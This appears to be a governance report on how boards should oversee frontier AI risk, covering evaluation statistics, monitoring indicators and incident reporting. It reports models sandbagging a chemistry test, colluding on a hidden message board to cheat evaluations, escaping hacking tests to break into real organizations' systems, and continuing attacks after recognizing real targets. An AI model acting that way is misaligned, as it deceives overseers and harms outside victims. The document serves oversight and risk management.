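Under Microsoft's framework, evaluators estimate what the model could do with the resources available to the attackers in the threat scenario, which is a sensible rule for how much effort to put into testing. If a criminal group could spend $10,000 attacking one hospital, a $500 cap in the test is too low.

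A model may also recognize a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues list it among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model deliberately got some questions wrong on a chemistry test after reading that developers would not deploy a model that did too well. Testers can check for sandbagging by giving the model a little extra training on similar tasks. A large jump in the score suggests that the model was holding back, though the original instructions may have been poor instead.

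Finally, a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so testers measure ability with the safeguards off and test the safeguards separately. OpenAI reported that when testers used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate doesn't make Astra any less capable of hacking, so the board needs to see capability results and refusal rates in separate rows.

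### Why a score can be too high

Even if nobody picks favorable tests, a score can overstate what a model can do. The most familiar cause is test items leaking into the training data. SWE-bench is a public test in which models fix bugs in real software projects. Shanchao Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models given only a description of the problem could name the file containing the bug up to 76% of the time. The best result for projects outside the test was 53%, so the models had probably memorized some of the answers.

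An inflated score on a test of a dangerous ability at least errs on the side of caution. But once a company finds that some test tasks have leaked into training data, it may dismiss high scores that are genuine. It can avoid this by holding back some tasks that no model has seen and reporting the score on those separately.

Models can also cheat. The OpenAI models that shared a secret message board used it to swap ideas for cheating on questions about their hacking abilities, The Washington Post reported in *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Testers should therefore read a sample of the successful attempts. If three out of 20 involved cheating, about 15% of all the successes are suspect. In a hacking test, though, a model that breaks into another computer to steal the answers has shown the ability the testers were worried about. The report should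 mention such cases even if they don't count toward the score.

### Tests that have become too easy

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark. A perfect score shows only that the model is at least as good as the test can measure, so the next model will also score 100%, however much more dangerous it is.

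A harder test can still distinguish GPT-6 Astra from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" group. Sol had scored between 14% and 17% at the easy, medium and hard levels. Since Sol's scores barely varied and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, difficulty for people is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for a model. Directors therefore shouldn't take much comfort from a report that a model "only solves the easy tasks."

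Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once," which is a different measure from an average success rate. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). "At least once" is the more relevant measure if a real attacker could keep trying, but directors need to know which of the two a report is using.

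### What 12 successes in 100 tasks can show

If a model succeeds at 12 of 100 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could easily be somewhat higher or lower than 12%. A 95% interval gives the plausible range. Statisticians calculate it by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

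Here p is the observed rate (0.12), n is the number of tasks (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is (0.139 ± 0.067) ÷ 1.038, or roughly 7% to 20%.

If the board's limit is 15%, this test has not shown which side of it the model is on. A model with a true rate of exactly 15% would get 12 or fewer successes about a quarter of the time. A chart with traffic-light colors would still show 12% as green, so the page should compare the whole interval with the limit:

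| Successes in 100 tasks | 95% interval | Status against a 15% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2% to 11% | Below |
| 12 | 7% to 20% | Unresolved |
| 25 | 18% to 34% | Above |

For the most serious harms, the company should treat "unresolved" as a crossed limit. If "unresolved" counted as safe, the company would have a reason to keep its tests small. This rule will delay models that are probably fine, since the best single estimate is below 15%, but management can fix that by running a larger test. With 72 successes in 600 tasks, also 12%, the interval would be 9.6% to 14.8%, all below 15%.

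The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If they are ten tasks with ten slight variations each, the test may be hardly more informative than one with ten tasks. The interval also doesn't cover errors from weak tools or leaked answers, and adding more tasks doesn't correct them.

Long tests are often run only a few times. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence of progress is that the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute pointed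 out that notable jumps in ability do not always require a new release, so reports of test results should name the exact version of the model.

The Institute's figures also show that a small difference between models' scores can mean little. The Institute put GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on its expert tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. The Institute's April report had put Mythos Preview at 73%.

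### The Institute's test of OpenAI's Astra models

On December 1, 2026, the Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from the hardest simulated network it had built. Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The Institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in its earlier simulations, the Institute did not plant a weak route for models to find.

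Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but it had no login for the company's systems. It had to obtain a scrambled form of the research department's main administrator password, which would give it control of the department's Windows machines. The Institute told the models only the goal, as Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
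| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its simulations before.

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, so the test conditions are a greater reason for caution than chance. The Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with the models. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond.

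A mistake in the router's settings also let a model make its connections look as if they came from inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the Institute said the models had effectively started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, the Institute will test models separately with and without a foothold.

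The error is less serious than it looks, because real attackers often get initial access with a stolen password or a deceptive email. But it leaves some doubt about whether the result meets one part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, which includes carrying out new "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Institute thinks the results support the Critical rating, though a skeptic could answer that an attack isn't end-to-end if it starts with partial access to the target.

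Other conditions made the test easier or less realistic. The systems lacked the latest security updates, one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But the Institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling," since better tools, larger budgets or human help could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more tokens or different instructions.

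OpenAI's board committee could have received all this in three sentences:

> The UK AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and told them to take control of a hardened simulated network. Both did so without human help in every completed run: GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start, so we don't know whether they could break into a real company from outside without being noticed. The results still support our Critical rating, and the models' full abilities are probably greater than the test showed. The test did not measure our safeguards, so the committee should read it together with our safeguard results before deciding who may use these models.

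This version leaves out the most widely reported result, a single run that took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, because it was the best run rather than a typical one. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had needed to build the network, which is a different task from attacking it.

The directors would have had little time to use the results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute tested the model from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published its own document on the model's tests and safeguards on November 17. Even if the Institute shared its findings immediately, the directors would have had only four days to consider them before that document came out.

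### Early-warning benchmarks

Thorough evaluations are slow and expensive, so some developers use cheaper tests to decide when they need one. Microsoft tests its most advanced models on six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It runs these tests during and after pretraining, after later training stages, and before deployment. It also repeats them at least every six months, because better tools and further training can improve an existing model. If a model shows frontier-level abilities, Microsoft then evaluates it in depth for specific dangers.

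Microsoft uses a benchmark as a leading indicator only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, which excludes tests that have become too easy. When a company replaces a benchmark, it should run both the old and the new one on at least one model so that directors can still follow the trend.

General benchmarks are an indirect warning of dangerous abilities, since a model can improve at mathematics without getting better at biology. Microsoft calls them the most useful leading indicator available but intends to move toward testing dangerous abilities directly. Google already runs such tests and sets an "alert threshold" on them, below the level it considers critical. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

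Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that an earlier Google model had already crossed an alert threshold for hacking. If every new model crosses the same threshold, directors learn nothing from further alerts. After the first alert, the company should add a higher threshold or report how much each new model's capability has changed since then.

In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, welcomed the earlier trigger but noted that Google had not explained the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm from weapons. It also found the level for stealthy models vague and noted that Google had not indicated which tests would show that a model had reached it. A board can't monitor how close a model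 is to a capability level that the company hasn't clearly defined.

### Measuring the distance to a threshold

Where a threshold is clear, the distance to it is a leading indicator, and directors will find it most useful expressed in months. The AI Security Institute estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

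Suppose a company's threshold is a task that takes an expert 16 hours, and its current model can manage four hours:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The threshold is two doublings away (log₂ 4 = 2), which is 16 months at the older rate and about nine at the newer one. If the required safeguards take a year to build, the newer rate means the company is already late, even though no model has crossed the threshold. The report should therefore show the months left until the threshold next to the months needed to build the safeguards.

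The formula assumes steady progress, but abilities can jump with a single release. The Institute had also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. A company should use the fastest plausible trend and add a margin.

Partial progress can also give a warning. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, though it completed all 32 in only three of its ten attempts. A board that saw only completed attacks would see no successes for several models and then a sudden one, while the number of steps completed would show the models getting closer.

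### Internal, contracted and government tests

| Source | Advantages | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own testers | They can start during training, use every version of the model and train it further | They work for the people who want to release it |
| Contracted testers | They bring their own tasks and can compare several companies' models | The company usually pays them and decides what they can access |
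| Government testers | They don't depend on the company's money and may have secret information about threats | They choose their own priorities, and their results may come too late |

The three can give very different impressions of the same model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on the Institute's hardest network but solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. These results are consistent, because taking over a simulated network and finding unknown flaws in real products require different skills. A director who received only one of them could be much too worried or much too relaxed.

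Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends using all three, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows, and calls for a law requiring government testing before the most advanced models are released. Until there is such a law, a board could require at least one outside result for each of the most serious threats before a release. When an outside score differs from the company's own by more than chance would explain, the testers on both sides should write a paragraph together explaining why.

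## Reporting on deployment decisions and incidents

Test results are of little use to directors who see them only after management has decided what to do with the model. A board needs a written record of each decision to release a model or let many employees use it, and a prompt report when something goes wrong. In 2026, many of the worst known incidents happened before release, during training and testing.

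### The record of a decision

The accountable executive should complete the record before deployment, because anyone who writes it afterwards already knows the outcome. This fictional example continues with Juniper, which has now finished training.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Let all 900 researchers and engineers run Juniper as an agent from June 15. No public release |
| Who decided | The chief executive, on June 10, subject to the board's approval of the exception below |
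| Evidence | Hacking test: 61 of 100 tasks (true rate probably 51% to 70%). Biology test: 29 of 100 (21% to 39%). An outside firm repeated both and got similar scores |
| Safeguards | Monitors cover 96% of agent activity. They caught 44 of 50 planted violations (88%; true rate probably 76% to 94%) |
| Known gaps | We do not monitor agents on rented computers, which make up the other 4% |
| Dissent | We asked all seven members of the safety team. Two want to wait until monitoring covers the rented computers. Their own statement follows this page |
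| Exception to policy | Our limit requires monitors to catch 90% of planted violations. The exception would end on July 15 |
| Time for testing | 12 working days. The testers asked for 20 and skipped all tasks longer than a day |
| Withdrawal | We will withdraw Juniper if an agent enters an outsider's system or the monitors' catch rate falls below 80%. In a drill on June 3, stopping every agent took 40 minutes |
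| Decision asked of directors | Approve the exception, or hold Juniper until the monitors meet the limit |

The entry on testing time includes what the testers asked for, because "12 working days" sounds reasonable on its own. The skipped tasks matter because staff will probably give Juniper jobs that last longer than a day.

The entry on dissent gives the number of people asked, since "no dissent" means little if nobody was asked. Dissenters should write their own statements, and the safety officer can pass on objections from people who don't want to sign one. On October 13, 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told British members of parliament that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). By the time an employee resigns and testifies,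 the board has usually lost its chance to act on the objection.

Directors should also get a list of proposals that the executive refused, delayed or changed, with one line on each. If they see only approvals, they can't tell whether the process ever stops anything.

### Which decisions directors should approve

A board can't study every update to every model, so it has to choose the decisions that need its vote.

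| Decision | Board's role |
| --- | --- |
| Any deployment that exceeds a risk limit | Approves in advance |
| Publishing a frontier model's weights | Approves in advance |
| Putting a model back into use after a serious incident | Approves in advance |
| First release or wide internal use of a new frontier model within the limits | Gets the record five working days before |
| Giving agents a major new permission, such as changing training code | Gets the record five working days before |
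| A small update within the range already tested | Sees it in the monthly figures |
| An emergency withdrawal | Gets a notice within 24 hours |

Publishing a model's weights is on the list because a company can't undo it. The House of Commons committee also treated irreversible release as a separate problem that needs stronger safeguards.

The argument for giving directors a veto over releases is that executives gain from a launch while much of the possible harm falls on outsiders. OpenAI's safety committee already has this power. A veto also helps the safety team even if the board never uses it, because management has to document its decisions well enough to defend them when questioned.

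However, directors are part-time and would mostly rely on information from the people who want their approval. Anthropic released new models in three consecutive months of 2026, and a board that votes every month on papers it barely has time to read is likely to start approving everything. A vote also lets the chief executive use the board's approval as an excuse if the model causes harm.

These objections are convincing for routine releases but not for exceptions to limits that the board set. Exceptions should be rare, and only the board is in a position to approve them, so management should not proceed without its explicit approval. When a decision requires only notice, management can proceed if the board does not respond within the notice period, provided that any two committee members can pause that period and call a meeting. The committee would have to be able to meet within a couple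 of days, or management could fairly complain about the delay.

### Why companies use their best models internally first

A company can use a new model for its own software and research as soon as training ends. A public release takes longer because the company has to build defenses against misuse by outside users and find enough computing power to serve customers. Using the model internally first also lets employees find faults before customers do. Some models are never released publicly.

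In the meantime, employees' agents may have access to training code, unreleased models and the monitoring system, which no customer's agent would have. An agent could damage these accidentally or deliberately, and a flaw it put into the training code could affect the next model. A dishonest employee could also misuse a model that lacks the public version's filters.

In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself," and that progress in AI had outpaced several risk management practices (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*). Toh (2026) argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

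The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including insufficient control over "internal pre-release deployment, training and containment" and the absence of mandatory incident reporting. The committee found that the Institute does valuable work but is not a regulator. The Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that they will disclose incidents or that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

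The committee wants the government, answering to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, but it acknowledges that most of the companies building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British law might therefore do little about what an American company does internally with an unreleased model. Until some government can inspect internal use, the company's directors may be the only people outside management with the authority to restrict it.

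The committee was right to group internal deployment with training and containment. If a board defined internal deployment as "employees using the model for their work," its indicators would not cover agents running in tests or training, as the agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 were.

### Indicators for internal use

The board's monthly figures could include these for Juniper, with invented numbers for July:

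| Indicator | Value | What to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents running at once, and total agent hours | 4,000 at the peak; 1.5 million hours | Did the monitoring team grow as fast? |
| Agents that can reach the internet; change training code; alter their own monitoring | 310; 45; none | How many still need the permission? |
| Agents without a named owner | 22 | Who would notice if one misbehaved? |
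| Share of agent hours monitored | 96% | What are the other agents allowed to do? |
| Alerts that nobody has resolved | 900; the oldest is 19 days old | Why is the oldest one still open? |
| Time to stop every agent in a drill | 40 minutes | Did the drill include the rented computers? |

Microsoft recommends that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. For high-stakes systems, it also recommends a "safety brake," a tested way to pause or shut down an agent from outside. The third and last rows of the table measure whether a company follows some of these recommendations.

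With a monitored share of 96%, agents still ran unmonitored for 60,000 hours in July. If the monitors catch 88% of violations on the computers they cover, they catch about 84% of all violations (0.96 × 0.88). This assumes that violations are equally common on monitored and unmonitored computers, and an agent that knew where the monitors were would be caught less often. The monitored share should therefore be 100% for the 45 agents that can change training code, whatever it is for the rest.

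Directors can judge a backlog of alerts more easily if it is reported as a waiting time. If staff resolve 450 alerts a day, 900 unresolved alerts are two days' work. An alert that has been open for 19 days must have been skipped repeatedly, perhaps because it was hard to explain, so a director has good reason to ask about it. If the number of agents doubled and alerts rose from 450 to 900 a day, the backlog would grow by 13,500 alerts in 30 days with the same staff.

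Directors could also get some of this information from independent evaluators who work inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving these evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would continuously examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate problems. A board committee should be among those they can escalate to. GovAI argues that working inside the company also allows stronger security controls over what the evaluators see.

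### The 2026 test incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records. On July 30, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, four of which affected the same organization (quoted in Willison, 2026).

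Anthropic's models thought, or had been told, that they were in a simulation when they compromised real-world systems during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm it had hired to help with testing, left the test environment connected to the internet. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked into another company's systems during a test. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the three companies' incidents involved the same vendor.

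*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) added a fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search had missed and which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four.

In another incident, one of OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website, in June. There it could read non-public files and write files to an internal server. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing misbehavior by its models in training and testing. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and file names, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached personal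 records. The agent may also have reached three other Australian government systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first three | Earliest in April | Late July | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September 9 |
| OpenAI, Medicare website | June 18 | August | September 23 |

Some people were suspicious of the disclosures. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua, in *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), that a warning about an unreleased model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it." Xinhua is China's state news agency and has its own reasons to print criticism of American companies, but his criticism is reasonable. He thought a company's failure to contain its own test mattered more than the model's skills. A board should likewise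 ask about containment before it hears about the model's abilities.

Andrew Soltan of Oxford University told Xinhua that this was not "AI going rogue on its own," because companies had deliberately turned off the safeguards. The missing safeguards explain part of what happened, but CyberScoop reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 found signs that it was on the open internet but dismissed them in its reasoning. Only the newest of the three, an internal model, stopped after concluding that the target was real.

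The AI Security Institute saw similar differences between models when it tested seven of them with internet access and with some safety filters off. Xinhua reported that the institute counted 19 actions that clearly broke the rules of the tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

### Indicators that could have warned the companies

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have been enough to find the bad runs. If reviewers had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, they would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six bad ones. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000. Checking the test environments would have taken much less work, since the same partner had built all of those involved in Anthropic's four incidents.

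| Leading indicator | What it might have revealed |
| --- | --- |
| Share of test environments that someone other than the builder has checked for outside connections | The open connection, before an agent used it |
| Share of test transcripts that staff or software review within a week | Anthropic's January incident, about seven months sooner |
| Share of planted violations that set off an alarm | OpenAI's weak monitoring, before June |
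| How often a model stops when it sees signs that its target is real | The difference between Opus 4.7 and the newer internal model |

OpenAI attributed its late discovery of the Hugging Face intrusion to poor monitoring and alarms, according to Forlini, and has since strengthened both.

The last indicator in the table is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates." In every case, the newer models first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real targets. A board should use this number to compare models, not to forecast how often a model would attack a real company.

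Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that by late August, AI companies and security firms were debating whether to connect their hacking tests to the internet. A connected test may be more realistic, but it exposes strangers to the model without their consent. A company that wants to run one should complete the same record it would for a deployment, including the conditions for stopping the test.

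### Severity classes

The top three tiers adapted from the oil industry can also serve as severity classes for incidents. Tier 3 includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't.

| Class | Example | How the board hears of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | A thief copies a frontier model's weights | By phone the same day, then a written notice within 24 hours |
| Tier 2 | An agent enters an outsider's system | Written notice within 24 hours |
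| Tier 3, luck prevented harm | A test environment is open to the internet for a week, and no agent uses the connection | Monthly count, with a description of the worst case |
| Tier 3, a safeguard prevented harm | The network blocks an agent's attempt to connect | Monthly count |

Directors should see near misses that a safeguard stopped separately from those in which only luck prevented harm. The first kind shows the company that its safeguard worked, but the second could happen again tomorrow with a worse result.

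Each incident also needs two ratings, one for the harm it did and one for the harm it could plausibly have done. On present evidence, the Medicare incident would get a low rating for actual harm, but its potential harm was much greater because the agent could write files to a government server. A company that rated only actual harm might have kept the incident off the board's agenda.

### Time to detection and time to repair

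Four dates are enough to judge how a company handled an incident: when it began, when staff noticed it, when they stopped it, and when they fixed the underlying weakness. Time to detection is measured from when the incident began to when staff noticed it, and time to repair from then until they fixed the weakness. The company should count a weakness as fixed only after someone other than the person who fixed it has retested it. Stopping an incident is usually faster than fixing the weakness. Anthropic, for example, ended the danger before it had fixed the underlying problem by halting all its hacking tests while it investigated.

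If an incident affects another organization, the report should add a fifth date, when a responsible person there confirmed receiving the warning. Companies can't assume that victims already know, since two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

The agent entered the Medicare website on June 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), and OpenAI told the government on September 10, 84 days later. OpenAI discovered the incident in August, so it took at least 44 days to notice and then between 10 and 40 more to send a warning. Most of the delay was probably in detection, but the time between discovery and warning was entirely within OpenAI's control. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported that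 the warning went to a public inbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about both the delay and how OpenAI delivered the warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays within the Australian government too. A company could avoid some of these problems by keeping a list of emergency contacts, though it can't list a contact for every possible victim. The law may also set deadlines for telling regulators.

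Average detection times can mislead directors. Suppose a company detected four incidents after 1, 2, 2 and 3 days, an average of two. It then searches its old records and finds a fifth that went unnoticed for 200 days. The average rises to almost 42 days, although the company has become better at finding incidents. Management should report the median, which is still two days, along with the longest time, and list incidents from old records separately, so that it has no reason to avoid searching for them.

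### When near-miss reports rise

A rising number of near misses may mean the company is becoming more dangerous, or that people are reporting more of them. Reporting is likely to increase after a company makes it easier or safer for staff to speak up. Microsoft wants governments to separate mandatory reporting of critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. A company can protect such sharing internally by promising not to punish anyone for a near miss they report promptly.

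Directors can get a better idea of which explanation is right if the company counts near misses in two independent ways. Suppose staff report the ones they notice, and auditors separately look for them in a sample of the computer logs. The overlap between the two lists shows roughly what share the staff are reporting:

estimated total = staff reports × auditors' finds ÷ near misses on both lists

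| | Spring | Summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff reports | 20 | 36 |
| Auditors' finds | 30 | 30 |
| On both lists | 12 | 27 |
| Share of auditors' finds that staff had also reported | 40% | 90% |
| Estimated total | 50 | 40 |

Staff reports rose by 80%, but the estimated total fell by a fifth. A director who saw only the first row would have worried more about the later quarter, even though its estimated total was lower.

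The method tends to underestimate the totals, because obvious near misses end up on both lists and subtle ones on neither. The numbers are also so small that chance could explain the drop from 50 to 40, but it is unlikely to explain the improvement in reporting. The board should also compare the totals with the number of agent hours.

If Tier 2 incidents rise at the same time, directors should be slower to accept that reporting has improved. But they also need to ask when the incidents happened, because a company that searched its old records, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, would report a sudden increase in incidents that were already months old.

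## Detecting manipulated figures

Comparing the problems staff report with those auditors find works well when everyone wants an accurate count, but some managers would prefer a lower one because a bonus, a release date or their reputation depends on it. In several well-documented scandals, directors received figures that were technically accurate but badly misleading.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

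An indicator is only a proxy for what directors care about, so a company can improve the figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Suppose a company can't release its model until a filter stops 95% of staged attacks, and the filter now stops 90%. Building a better filter takes three months, while deleting the hardest attacks from the test takes an afternoon. Before the release depended on the figure, nobody had a reason to delete those attacks, and the figure was a good guide to how well the filter worked.

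Figures can be manipulated without anyone lying. Most indicators involve choices between reasonable methods, and a team under pressure that makes ten such choices, picking the method that gives the better-looking number each time, can report a figure far from the true value.

Manipulation takes four main forms:

- **Changing the model or definition.** The company calculates the figure in a new way, and it improves although the facts are the same.
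- **Choosing what to count.** The figure is correct but covers only the part that looks good.
- **Moving the threshold.** The figure stays where it was, and the company raises the limit or renames the category.
- **Discouraging reports.** Bad events happen and nobody writes them down.

Discouraging reports is usually the hardest to detect, because nobody has to edit a file or a slide to bring it about.

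### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay their debts. One trader held positions so large that other traders called him "the London Whale." He worked for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits. A US Senate subcommittee reconstructed the events in its March 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

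JPMorgan set limits on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012, trades by its Chief Investment Office (CIO) pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Risk managers told the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that a new model would soon cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, and he approved their request to raise the limit temporarily to $140 million. When the new model came into use at the end of the month, the CIO's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not shrunk. The traders kept buying, and the portfolio roughly tripled in the first quarter.

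JPMorgan's own investigators later found a mistake in the new model's spreadsheets. To measure how much prices moved, the modeler had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so price movements probably looked about half as large as they were.

Other signals were much worse. The CIO breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. A separate measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage." In April the bank published an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

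JPMorgan's management did not adequately inform the board's audit committee of other facts before the bank filed its first-quarter report. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013), senior management knew by late April that the bank's investment division used far more conservative prices than the Chief Investment Office (CIO) for the same kind of derivatives. Those prices would have added about $750 million to the CIO's first-quarter losses. Trading partners also valued some positions at $500 million less than the CIO did, and some executives had reservations about signing internal statements in support of the accounts. JPMorgan admitted the failure to inform the committee and paid about $920 million in penalties to four regulators.

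The Senate investigators thought the CIO had wanted the new model because it lowered the figure, while people at the bank had believed the old one overstated the risk. Directors didn't need to settle this disagreement. If they had seen the old model's $132 million beside the new model's $66 million, for the same positions on the same day, they could have asked which figure to believe before the portfolio grew.

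### Wells Fargo's 230 dismissals

Managers in Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, pressed employees to meet sales targets, so employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, and the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the independent directors prepared with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, describes how the committee got a misleading answer.

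A draft of the presentation stated that about 1% of employees in the regional bank had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and 2014. When a lawyer questioned the basis for that number, the head of internal investigations defended the data and reported 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The participants in a conference call deleted the 1% figure, and everyone investigators later interviewed said they could not remember why. Emails suggest that the Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, argued that the figure was unreliable and that the Community Bank's head, Carrie Tolstedt, supported her.

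On May 19 the committee heard that an investigation had led to 230 dismissals. The number was accurate, but it covered only a narrow search for employees who had made at least 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers in three months, which kept the bank from calling those customers to ask about the service. Directors left the meeting thinking that 200 to 300 people had lost their jobs, mostly in Southern California. The total for the two years was about 2,500, or 11 times what they had heard.

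The committee had also been getting good news for months. In February 2015, management lowered its risk rating for sales practices from high to medium, and internal auditors reported that their 2014 audits had found the controls on those practices effective. In April, Tolstedt told the committee that 93% of branches had acceptable scores for sales quality.

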